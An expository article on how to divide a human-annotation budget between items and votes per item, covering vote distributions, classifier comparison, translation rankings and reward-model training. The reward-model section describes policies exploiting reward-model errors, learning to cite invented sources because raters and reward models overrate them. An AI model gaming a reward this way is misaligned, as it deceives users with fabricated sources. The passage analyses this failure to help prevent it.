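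Extra votes don't remove noise from the shares either. If 20% of raters click at random, an item that splits attentive raters 90–10 will show an 82–18 split, however many votes the project buys. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work on vote distributions for overlooking this mixture of noise and signal.

### Learning a distribution from single votes

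Suppose a model predicts that a share m of people will find the joke funny. Training it on the full distribution gives a loss of

−0.7 ln m − 0.3 ln(1 − m),

which is lowest when m is 0.7. Training it on one random vote gives a loss of −ln m 70% of the time and −ln(1 − m) 30% of the time, so the average loss is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of possible answers. Sampling single votes only makes the training steps noisier, by an amount that depends on 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. That comes to 0.42 for a 70–30 item and about 0.10 for a 95–5 item.

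Their method draws a new vote for each item on every training pass. If a project buys only one vote per item, the model trains on that same vote every time and may memorise it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on 10,000 photographs with about 50 votes each, training for 200 passes over the data. The loss on unseen photographs was 0.50 when they drew a new vote on every pass, and rose to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67 when they kept each vote for 5, 10 and 50 passes. Training on majority labels gave an even higher loss of 0.73.

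With one vote per item, a model can learn how raters disagree only by combining votes across items. If 20 jokes each split people 70–30, one vote on each gives the model as much information about that split as 20 votes on one joke, as long as the model treats the jokes alike. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) makes this assumption explicit. Its model sorts items into clusters, gives each cluster one vote distribution, and replaces each item's few votes with its cluster's distribution before training.

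Pooling votes across similar-looking jokes is misleading if people divide differently on each one. Suppose half the jokes split people 95–5 between "funny" and "not funny", and the other half split them 45–55. With one vote per joke, about 70% of the votes will be "funny", the same as if every joke split people 70–30. With two votes per joke, the raters would agree on about 70% of the jokes, compared with 58% if every joke split people 70–30. If the model can't identify the contested jokes from their text, it needs more votes on each joke to do so.

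Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, found that collecting several votes on some items can be worthwhile. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared 150,000 single votes with 145,000 single votes plus ten votes on each of 500 items. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted vote shares match the real ones. For example, predicting a 90–10 split for an item whose real split is 70–30 gives a KL divergence of 0.15.

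On one test set, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.37 when Zhang and colleagues mixed the ten-vote items in with the rest, and to 0.22 when they trained on the ten-vote items last. However, the 500 ten-vote items came from the same collection as the test items, while the single votes came from a different one, so some of the improvement may come from training on that collection. With a budget of only 1,000 votes, two votes on each of 500 items gave an error of 0.453, compared with 0.467 for one vote on each of 1,000 items. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this small advantage would hold for larger budgets.

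### How many votes per item a model can use

Kohli (2026) measured how quickly further votes on the same items stop helping in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Kohli used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 natural language inference items with 100 votes each, and trained a language model on 2,179 of them, using random subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes per item. The model was then tested on other items.

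The two main metrics were KL divergence, which measures how closely the predicted vote shares match the real ones, and entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained on majority labels and 100% is the score of one trained on all 100 votes.

| Votes per item | Improvement in matching the vote shares | Improvement in identifying contested items |
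|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The two columns differ because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking items by how contested they are also requires estimating the smaller shares. Three votes on a 70–30 item are unanimous 37% of the time, and the item then looks the same as one nobody disputes.

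Kohli repeated the test on DICES, the safety-rating dataset, using 990 chatbot conversations with at least 58 votes each. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in matching the shares but only 62% of the improvement in identifying contested conversations. With 20 votes, the figures were 97% and 90%. The pattern therefore isn't limited to natural language inference, although the exact numbers will vary between tasks.

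A project can get part of the first improvement without buying extra votes. *Label smoothing* makes every training label less certain by the same amount, such as by turning "100% yes" into "90% yes". In Kohli's main comparison, the best smoothing setting reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, while training on all 100 votes reduced it to 0.136. But smoothing treats every item alike, so it did nothing to identify the items that divide people, which is what real votes are most valuable for.

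Kohli kept the same items throughout, so the percentages don't show whether the votes would have been better spent on new items. Three votes on each training item come to about 6,500 votes, and 100 votes on each to about 218,000. Kohli leaves open how to divide a fixed budget between items and votes.

### Why spreading votes won

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* compared ways of dividing a fixed budget, using panels of three raters who labelled the emotion in each turn of a conversation. One experiment hid one rater's vote and measured how much better a forecaster could predict it after seeing the other two votes on the same turn, one at a time. The table shows the results converted to the average increase in the probability the forecaster gave to the hidden vote.

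| Dataset | After the first vote | After the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations) | 79% | 25% |
| M3ED (scenes from television series) | 78% | 20% |
| EmoWOZ (task-oriented dialogues) | 20% | 7% |

The budget tests used a different task, in which the forecaster saw votes on one turn and predicted how the whole panel would label the next. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* compared spreading the votes as evenly as possible with buying all three votes on some turns and none on the rest, at averages of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 votes per turn. Spreading won at all five budgets on each of three datasets, which gives the 15 tests mentioned earlier.

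The result arises because each further vote on the same turn reduces the loss by less. On IEMOCAP, the first vote on a turn reduced the loss by 0.558, the second by 0.146 and the third by 0.004. Three votes on one turn therefore reduced the total loss by 0.708, while one vote on each of three turns reduced it by 1.674. On M3ED, the third vote still reduced the loss by 0.119, much less than the 0.554 from a first vote.

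This result supports single votes less strongly than 15 wins out of 15 might suggest. The forecaster was trained on conversations in which every turn had three votes, and those votes showed how panels tend to divide. A project that bought only single votes from the start would have no such data. The concentrated plan was also extreme, because it left many turns with no votes.

An adaptive plan sometimes did better than spreading votes evenly. It predicted how much each turn would benefit from another vote, using only information available before anyone voted. With an average of one vote per turn, it reduced the loss by a further 0.094 on IEMOCAP and 0.119 on M3ED, but increased it by 0.021 on EmoWOZ. A simpler rule, which favoured turns where the two most likely emotions were nearly tied, increased the loss on M3ED by 0.070. A forecast can be uncertain because people really do disagree, and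 another vote won't resolve that disagreement.

For harmful language, the text partly predicts which items will divide people. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted the spread of ratings from the text alone. Their best predictions correlated with the actual spread at 0.31 to 0.45 on three datasets. They suggest collecting more votes on controversial items and fewer on others. However, their models often underestimated the spread on items with the most sharply opposed ratings, which are the most important ones to identify under such a plan.

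### Who votes

Everything so far assumes that raters are a random sample of the people whose views matter. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 90% of the first but only 30% of the second would call a certain kind of post offensive, or 60% overall. If all the raters come from the first group, the estimate converges to 90% as votes are added, and it looks more certain even though it is wrong.

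One vote per post can be enough to fix this. If a project collects one vote on each of 1,000 similar posts, 500 from each group, its estimate of the 60% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The result depends on who the raters are across the whole dataset. A higher K helps only if the project needs to know how the groups divide on each post, and then the extra votes have to come from both groups.

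Projects can plan for this by choosing raters to cover the range of views, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does, but it is hard to know which groups to use. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for characteristics of raters and texts that predicted ratings in four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. Instead, groups differed on particular kinds of text. In one dataset, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'.

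Groups with similar demographics can still vote differently. Maurer and colleagues split more than 4,000 raters of the same comments into two demographically similar halves, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. Some of the other effects may have narrowly missed the threshold in one half, so this doesn't prove that the halves held different views. But it suggests that filling demographic quotas with a few people each is risky. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise attributes much of the disagreement in its case study to stable differences between individual raters, beyond what ambiguity in the items could explain.

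Who votes on which item also matters. In one of the datasets, with about four votes per item, posts with many non-standard words happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues treat the apparent link between religion and ratings as an accident of sampling. Assigning raters to items at random makes such accidents less likely.

Predicting how each rater would vote requires a different plan. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this on many subsets of seven datasets. Among subsets with 18 or fewer raters, the benefit of modelling individuals correlated more strongly with the number of votes per rater (0.42) than with the number of raters (0.16). On most datasets, the benefit levelled off after a couple of hundred votes per rater.

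A budget of 30,000 votes covers 150 raters at 200 votes each, which is enough to learn the tastes of those 150 people. Using 3,000 raters with ten votes each may be a better choice for representing a varied population. Both plans are possible with one vote per item.

### From factual to contested tasks

As a task becomes more contested, the best number of votes per item, K, rises, but only if items cost money. In the earlier formula for estimating an average, the best K rises with the variance of votes on the same item and falls with the variance between items. On a contested task, votes on the same item vary more, and vote shares differ less from item to item, than on a factual task, where most people agree about each item.

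In the table, half the items lean towards "yes" and half lean equally far towards "no". Each vote comes from a new rater.

| Typical split on an item | Best K if items are free | Best K if an item costs as much as a vote | Best K if an item costs as much as ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80–20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 60–40 | 1 | 5 | about 15 |

The first row might describe deciding whether a photograph contains a person, and the last judging whether a joke is funny. Even when items are free, a contested task needs more people. Twenty careful raters may be enough for the photographs, because any of them would give nearly the same answers, but with the jokes, the raters' shared sense of humour could distort the whole dataset.

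For training a model to predict vote distributions, the evidence favours collecting one vote on most items and more votes on a smaller set. The smaller set shows how much similar-looking items differ and whether the model is overconfident. Kohli's results suggest about ten votes on each item in that set for checking the predicted shares, and 20 to 50 for checking whether the model can identify contested items. A project that needs a reliable distribution for each item, perhaps to publish the shares, has to buy that many votes on every item and therefore cover fewer items. Even then, the shares may not show which answer has the higher average utility.

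### Unclear instructions

A sceptic could reply that much of this apparent subjectivity comes from unclear instructions. In one ChaosNLI item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that a woman is listening to music. The second follows from the first if "follows" means "is probably true", but not if it means "must be true". Three of the five original raters said that it followed, but when researchers later asked 100 people, only seven said so.

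If the true share of raters choosing "follows" was 7%, five random raters would produce a majority for it only about 0.3% of the time. The two groups may therefore have understood the task differently. This is weak evidence, though, because a dataset of over 3,000 items will contain some flukes, and Zhang, Gong and Choi chose this item as an illustration.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Some involved uncertainty about what the sentences meant, while others involved raters' biases or features of the task itself. Counting every split vote as a difference of opinion would therefore overstate how subjective the task is.

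But better instructions don't remove all disagreement. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), two raters attended a tutorial on four labelling tasks, then labelled items independently using the same written rules. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 on one task but 0.60 to 0.71 on the other three. These figures are rough because they come from two raters and 40 items per task.

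The seven datasets that Sarumi and colleagues compared also give the sceptic little support. Three had instructions that discouraged personal judgement, and their agreement was between 0.25 and 0.35 on a similar scale. Two encouraged personal judgement, and their agreement was 0.52 and 0.58. Telling raters to follow a common standard therefore doesn't guarantee that they will agree, but because the tasks were different, these figures don't show that strict instructions reduce agreement.

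Whether a project should try to remove a disagreement depends on what it wants to learn. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a comment that criticises men for calling their girlfriends insulting names, and quotes the insults. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive. If a company wants to enforce a rule, it can tell raters whether quoted insults count, which may settle thousands of similar cases without buying more votes. But if it wants to know what people find offensive, that instruction would replace the raters' opinions with the company's.

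A small pilot can help find such cases before the main round of annotation. Ten votes on each of 50 items use 500 votes, less than 2% of a budget of 30,000. Where raters split, the team can ask people on both sides to explain their answers. If they understood the question differently, the team can rewrite the instructions and ask new raters about the same items. If the split remains even though both sides now understand the question the same way, the team can treat it as a real difference of opinion and make sure its raters include enough people from each side.

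## Measuring which of two models is better

Developers also buy votes for the test sets they use to find out which of two models is better. Published advice on how many votes to buy per item seems contradictory. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one vote per item is best for comparing two yes-or-no classifiers if the budget is large enough. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the best number is often above ten and sometimes above 100.

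Much of the conflict comes from different ideas of what a test should measure. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one right answer, while Pandita and colleagues often score how closely a model reproduces the distribution of raters' votes. The simulated models in Pandita and colleagues' work also give more responses per item whenever raters cast more votes, so a large K improves the model data as well as the human data.

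### Two classifiers and one right answer

In Dorner and Hardt's setting, each vote is right with a probability q above one half. The project collects K votes on each item, treats the majority answer as correct, and picks the classifier that matches more of these answers. The aim is to choose the K that gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier.

Items on which the classifiers agree cannot affect the result. On the others, a correct label favours the classifier that was right and a wrong label favours its rival. If the better classifier is more accurate by ε, its expected lead on the test is (2q − 1)ε with one vote per item. With K votes the lead is (2M_K(q) − 1)ε, where M_K(q) is the accuracy of the majority. Majority voting therefore multiplies the lead by

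(2M_K(q) − 1)/(2q − 1).

Spreading the same votes over K times as many items, with one vote each, leaves the lead unchanged but divides its standard error by √K. Single votes are better if √K is larger than the ratio above. For three votes, the ratio is 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, and √3 is about 1.73, so single votes are better.

Suppose two classifiers are right 80% and 82% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and raters are right 70% of the time. The table shows the results possible with 30,000 votes.

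| Votes per item (K) | Items (N) | Expected lead (points) | Standard error (points) | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 97.0% |
| 11 | 2,727 | 1.69 | 1.06 | 94.4% |

Part of the loss comes from reducing the votes to a majority. If the project scored the classifiers against all three votes separately, the chance in the second row would rise to 98.5%, which is still lower than with single votes.

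A majority of three raters helps more when the raters are less accurate, but never enough to beat spending the same budget on more comparisons. The ratio is 1.18 when raters are 90% accurate and 1.42 when they are 70% accurate, and it approaches a limit of 1.5 as they get close to guessing. Variation in item difficulty usually weakens the case for majorities further.

This argument is not yet a proof. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only an upper limit on the chance of a wrong pick, and that limit might be looser for one plan than for the other. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as a test grows. If an item favours the better classifier with probability x, the worse one with probability y and neither with probability z, the chance of error falls roughly in line with

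(2√(xy) + z)^N.

In the example, this quantity falls by a factor of ten with every 22,000 votes if each item gets one vote, and with every 33,000 votes if each item gets three.

The theorem covers only large enough budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any budget. They calculated the chance of picking the better classifier in almost five billion settings, with between one and 1,001 items and majority votes among three or 11 raters. Wherever their assumptions held, single votes did at least as well as majority votes, apart from differences of around one in a trillion that they attribute to rounding.

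The advantage of single votes grows when a benchmark has to find the best of many classifiers. Suppose the raters and the rival classifiers are 75% accurate, the best classifier is ten points better, and the budget is 1,500 votes. Dorner and Hardt's formula then guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 classifiers with one vote per item, but only about three classifiers with three votes per item.

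Dorner and Hardt suggest that repeated votes might become more competitive if the project bought a third vote only when the first two differed. This helps, but one vote per item is still better. With 70% accurate raters, this plan uses 2.42 votes per item on average, and √2.42 is 1.56, still more than 1.42. The same is true for any other accuracy above one half.

### When single votes are not best

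Dorner and Hardt give three exceptions. One is a project that needs to know how accurate a classifier is, rather than which classifier is better. In the example above, scoring against single votes would rank the two classifiers correctly but put their accuracies at about 62.0% and 62.8%, instead of the true 80% and 82%.

Collecting one vote per item can also be the worse choice when items are expensive. By the same ratio, if raters are 70% accurate, three votes per item become as good as one when an item costs about as much as a vote. If raters are 90% accurate, an item has to cost about four times as much as a vote, because there are fewer mistakes for the extra votes to correct.

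The remaining exception arises when raters' mistakes favour the worse classifier. Suppose that X and Y give different answers on 100 of every 1,000 posts. X matches the population's majority on 60 of them, where people split 55–45, and Y matches it on the other 40, where people split 95–5. X is the better classifier if the majority is always right. But with one vote per post, X gains an expected lead of only 60 × 0.1 = 6 posts, while Y gains 40 × 0.9 = 36. Y wins the test, and adding more posts makes that result more certain. X would win only with more than 90 votes per post.

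The theorem assumes that raters are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. It also assumes that uneven difficulty doesn't weaken majority votes mainly on the items that only the worse classifier gets right, where wrong labels help the better one. In the numerical tests, single votes still did better than majority votes in two-thirds of the settings where the accuracy assumption failed.

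Ranking Y higher may also be the right result. If the classifiers filter posts for individual users, a randomly chosen user will agree with Y more often than with X. Resnick and colleagues prove that when a model's value depends on each person's own judgement, scoring it against one rater at a time gives an unbiased estimate of its expected value, while scoring it against a panel's combined votes can introduce bias. A project that uses majority labels therefore also chooses to count a post on which raters split 55–45 as heavily as one on which they split 95–5.

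### Stable rankings of translation systems

In many evaluations, people rate each model's output directly instead of comparing it with an answer key. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* examined this kind of evaluation with professional translators, who marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. The type and severity of each error determined its penalty. Three translators rated every translation, and the researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies.

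*Stable ranking probability* is the chance that a second study of the same design agrees with every statistically significant difference in the first. If the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D, the second has to rank both A above B and C above D, but its differences don't have to be significant.

Single ratings on n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than double ratings on n/2 documents, for both language pairs. However, the raters were experts, and no translation had more than three ratings. A stable ranking can also be wrong if the raters share a bias.

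Rankings for English–German were about twice as stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without this restriction. A strict rater or a difficult document then lowers every system's score, so neither has much effect on the differences between systems.

Even with this pairing, rating each document once was better because the systems' relative quality varied from document to document. One system may translate news well and conversation badly, and only rating more documents can average out that variation. If documents differed only in difficulty, the pairing would make a second rating of the same document as useful as a rating of a new one.

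A project that ranks several models also has to divide its ratings among them. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* recommends giving the leading models more, since the order of the weakest models rarely matters. If the importance of ranking a model correctly is proportional to 1/rank², the best plan is to give each model ratings in proportion to 1/rank. With five models and 30,000 ratings, the current leader would get about 13,100 and the model in last place about 2,600, instead of 6,000 each. The proof assumes that ratings vary equally for every model, which wasn't true of the paper's translation data.

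### Simulations that favour many votes

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied ratings on a scale, such as how toxic a comment is. Few datasets have enough votes per item to test large values of K directly. They therefore fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets, including toxic comments, hate speech and product reviews, and drew artificial data as follows:

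1. For each of N items, draw the average and the spread of people's ratings.
2. Draw K ratings from that distribution to represent the human votes.
3. Draw K responses from the same distribution to represent model A, which is therefore an ideal model.
4. Shift the item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε, and draw K responses to represent model B.
5. Score both models against the human votes, and test whether the difference is statistically significant.

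Model A is better by construction, so an efficient plan should detect the difference with few votes. One of the scores Homan and colleagues used was mean absolute error, the gap between the average human rating and the model's average response. With ε = 0.1, 100 votes per item gave the strongest results on six of the seven datasets, and ten votes per item did on the other. On the toxic comments, 2,000 votes were enough when they covered only 20 comments. Homan and colleagues concluded that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance with this score.

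They also measured "wins", the share of items on which A was closer than B to the human average. They concluded that extra items help this score more than extra votes do. Their results support this only weakly, since 100 votes per item was best for wins on six of the seven datasets when ε was 0.1. Fewer votes per item did better on several datasets when the difference between the models was larger.

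Pandita and colleagues extended the simulator to tasks with separate categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes and up to 500 votes per item, and compared four scores:

- accuracy, which reduces both the human votes and the model's responses to their most common answer and counts matches;
- total variation, the distance between the two distributions, which is 0.1 for a 70–30 split and a 60–40 split;
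- wins, the share of items on which one model's distribution is closer than the other's to the human one;
- KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The table gives the best K for each score at the smallest budget that reached significance, with that budget in brackets.

| Dataset (possible answers) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
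| Toxic comments (2) | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 1 (2,500) | 200 (1,000) |
| D3code, offensive posts (2) | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 60 (2,500) | 100 (1,000) |
| DICES, chatbot safety (3) | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 20 (1,000) | 300 (1,000) |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view (5) | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 1 (250) | 1 (250) |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes (12) | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 80 (500) | 500 (500) |

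For accuracy with two possible answers, these results agree closely with Dorner and Hardt's. The large values of K come mainly from scores that compare whole distributions. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend more items for tests against the majority vote and more raters for tests of the range of opinion. This advice fits the data better than the more general conclusion in *Forest vs Tree* that increasing K is often more effective than increasing N.

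Accuracy may need more votes when there are many possible answers, a case that Dorner and Hardt leave open. In further simulations where one answer was more common than the rest, the best K for accuracy was 1, 2, 4, 10 and 80 for tasks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 answers, respectively. With 12 answers, a single vote often differs from the most popular answer, but the wrong votes are spread over so many answers that a few more votes can identify it. The number of answers isn't the only factor, since one vote was best on the job tweets, which had five answers.

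The best number of votes per item, K, also depends on how the project defines reliability. For total variation, K between 40 and 240 gave the strongest evidence that model A was better, but K between 1 and 10 gave the narrowest confidence intervals.

### Why the simulations need so many votes

Some of the large values of K come from how total variation behaves with few votes. Suppose an item splits people 70–30. One model correctly predicts 70% for the more popular answer, and another predicts 100%. The table shows each model's expected distance from the observed vote shares, so lower scores are better.

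| Votes on the item | Model that predicts 70% | Model that predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With one vote per item, the overconfident model wins, and adding more items wouldn't change that. A test that uses total variation therefore needs several votes per item.

Squared error and the training loss discussed earlier don't have this problem. Against a single vote, the accurate model has an expected squared error of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. A project can therefore use one vote per item to test which of two models predicts vote distributions better.

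Another reason is that when K is one, the simulator compares a single human vote with a single response from each model, although a developer can usually draw many responses at little cost. Suppose people split 70–30 on every item, model A's responses also split 70–30, and model B's split 60–40. With one response from each model, A matches the human vote 58% of the time and B matches it 54% of the time. The project would need about 1,100 items for a 95% confidence interval around the expected difference to exclude zero.

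If the project instead draws enough responses from each model to know its proportions, and scores those proportions by squared error, it needs about 320 items. Each item still has only one human vote, so all of the improvement comes from sampling the models more. Part of the benefit of a larger K in the simulator also comes from this extra sampling. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in that their simulator doesn't cover models that state probabilities.

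Extra model responses can also hide a real difference. In the same example, both models' most common answer is the popular one, so with enough responses both have perfect accuracy. In one set of simulations with 2,500 votes, Pandita and colleagues found that A had higher accuracy than B in 86% of runs with one vote per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. Classifiers that always give the same answer to an item don't have this problem, so it cannot explain Dorner and Hardt's result.

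The simulations also make it unusually easy to compare models with few items. On the 12-answer job tweets, the best plan for KL divergence spent all 500 votes on a single tweet. That can work in a simulation where A matches people's answers on every item and B differs only by random error. Real models have different strengths, so a test on one tweet would mostly show which model happened to suit that tweet. Low variance between items has the same effect in the earlier formula for the best K, because it makes extra votes on existing items look like a better use of the budget.

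Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their recommendations against newly collected votes because they couldn't afford enough annotations. Their follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real votes instead of drawing artificial ones, and it confirmed only some of the earlier results. For accuracy on the toxic comments, one vote per item was still best, but the required budget rose from 500 to 2,500 votes when the resampling kept together batches of comments that the same people had rated. For accuracy on DICES, the best K was 40, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found it to be 1. The best K therefore depends on details of the simulation as well as on the data and the score.

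### Matching the votes to the benchmark

The table gives a starting point for benchmarks whose items cost little and come from a larger population.

| What the benchmark scores | Example | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority answer, two possible answers | Does this post break a rule? | One |
| Match with the majority answer, many possible answers | Which of 12 job events does this tweet describe? | Possibly several, depending on a pilot |
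| Average rating of each model's output | How good is this translation? | One per output, with the same rater judging both models |
| Match with the vote distribution, by squared error | What share of people find this joke funny? | One, with many responses from each model |
| Match with the vote distribution, by total variation | The same question | Often dozens |

As with averages, more votes per item make sense in any row if items are expensive or the project has already covered every item on a fixed list.

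Dorner and Hardt name reward modelling as an important use of two-answer classification. To compare two reward models, a developer can check how often each gives the higher score to the response a rater chose. Collecting one vote on each of many comparisons is the best plan if raters' mistakes don't favour the worse reward model. But if one reward model does better on close comparisons and the other on lopsided ones, single votes and majority labels can rank them differently, as they did for X and Y. The developer then has to decide whether "better" means siding with the majority on more comparisons or agreeing with more individual votes.

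## Training a reward model on preference comparisons

A reward model can agree with raters on most test comparisons and still work poorly for training a policy. Test comparisons mostly contain ordinary responses, but training moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, including those that the reward model scores too high. A new comparison can correct such an error by covering a kind of response missing from the existing data, while another vote on an old comparison only makes the label on responses already in the dataset more reliable.

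### Why overrated responses matter

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and its errors average out to zero. But if a developer generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response will score about 4.6 points above average, while its true quality will be only about 2.3 points above average.

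The chosen response is still much better than average in this example. Optimisation does more harm when the errors are large and limited to a rare kind of response. Suppose one response in 10,000 cites an invented source, and the reward model scores such responses above all others because its training data contained none. Only about 0.02% of random pairs include one, so they barely affect the reward model's test accuracy. But if the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses, that response will cite an invented source 56% of the time.

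If one response in 10,000 cites invented sources, spending 30,000 votes on 30,000 comparisons would cover about six such responses among 60,000, with a 0.25% chance of covering none. Spending the same budget on three votes for each of 10,000 comparisons would cover about two among 20,000, with a 14% chance of covering none.

Neither collecting more comparisons nor adding raters per comparison helps if raters are impressed by sources they don't check. The reward model then learns the raters' shared bias toward answers that cite sources, and the policy learns to invent more sources.

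The example also suggests saving part of the budget until after a first round of training. If more than half of the new policy's responses cite invented sources, 20 comparisons between its responses will almost certainly include some that do, and someone who checks the sources can find them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

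s√(2 × min(D, ln(1 + 2pN))).

Here s is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, N is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response would suit a new prompt. D is the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model, measured by KL divergence. If D is the smaller term, the policy has too little freedom to use the information in the comparisons. If the other term is smaller, further movement risks raising the reward model's score without raising true reward.

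The 2N in the formula is the largest number of different responses that N comparisons can contain. A second vote on the same comparison adds no response, so it doesn't raise the formula's limit. New comparisons do raise it, but slowly. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises it by about 5% if p is 1 and 10% if p is 0.01. Reducing noise could easily help as much, since the limit doesn't account for how close a policy can get to it with noisy votes.

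In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its votes. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, then used each small model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The largest gain in true reward grew roughly as √(ln N), where N is the number of comparisons, even when noise reversed about a third of the votes. Returns to new comparisons therefore diminished sharply, but every comparison had only one vote, so the experiments don't show whether extra votes would have done better.

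### What different comparisons reveal

A simple reward model shows why variety matters. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey, a reward model can describe each response by a list of numbers, or *features*, and score it by a weighted sum of them. Let z be the difference between the features of A and those of B, and let w be the weights. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(w · z).

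Votes fix the weights precisely in some direction if the training loss rises steeply when the weights move that way. For a direction v, the curvature of the loss, which statisticians call *information*, is

Σ Kᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(zᵢ · v)²,

summed over the different comparisons. Kᵢ is the number of votes on comparison i, and pᵢ is the chance that a vote goes to A.

If v is at right angles to every zᵢ, all the terms are zero, whatever the number of votes. Moving the weights along v then doesn't change the predicted result of any comparison. If the number of different comparisons, N, is smaller than the number of features, d, the comparisons can't determine the weights along at least d − N independent directions.

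Suppose the only features are length and the number of sources. One response is a page longer than the other and cites one more source. If 73% of a very large number of raters prefer the longer response, the weights on length and sources must add up to about 1. But raters might care only about length, only about sources, or about both. If the reward model gives all the weight to length and the raters care only about sources, the policy will learn to write long answers without sources. A second comparison in which only the length differs would determine both weights.

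Liu, Shi and Sun give the number of features for several language models, including 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. With 30,000 votes, ten votes per comparison would cover only 3,000 comparisons and leave at least 1,096 directions in feature space unknown. Three votes per comparison would cover 10,000 comparisons, which is enough to estimate every direction, but less precisely than 30,000 comparisons with one vote each.

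The size of this loss is easy to work out if the feature differences follow a normal distribution and votes are close to evenly split. For a total of V votes, the variance of the estimated weights is then proportional to

1/(V − K(d + 1)).

The table compares this variance with that of one vote per comparison, for 4,096 features.

| Votes per comparison (K) | Variance with 30,000 votes | Variance with 300,000 votes |
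|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 times as large | 1.03 times |
| 5 | 2.7 times | 1.06 times |
| 7 | 20 times | 1.09 times |
| 10 | some directions unknown | 1.14 times |

Collecting repeated votes on the same comparison therefore hurts the reward model when there are few votes relative to features, and does almost no harm when there are many. The figures are only a guide, because developers usually train the whole language model, not just the final weights. Pretraining may also mean that only a small share of the features matter.

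New comparisons help only if they differ from the old ones. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that if all the responses to a prompt are nearly identical, some directions stay unknown no matter how many comparisons a project collects.

### When repeating a few comparisons is best

The same formula can also favour collecting repeated votes on one pair. Suppose length is the only feature and its weight is unknown. The information from one vote is p(1 − p)z², which grows with the difference in length, z, until about 92% of votes go to one side, and then falls. If the project could find a pair with that split, the best plan would be to spend the whole budget on votes for that pair.

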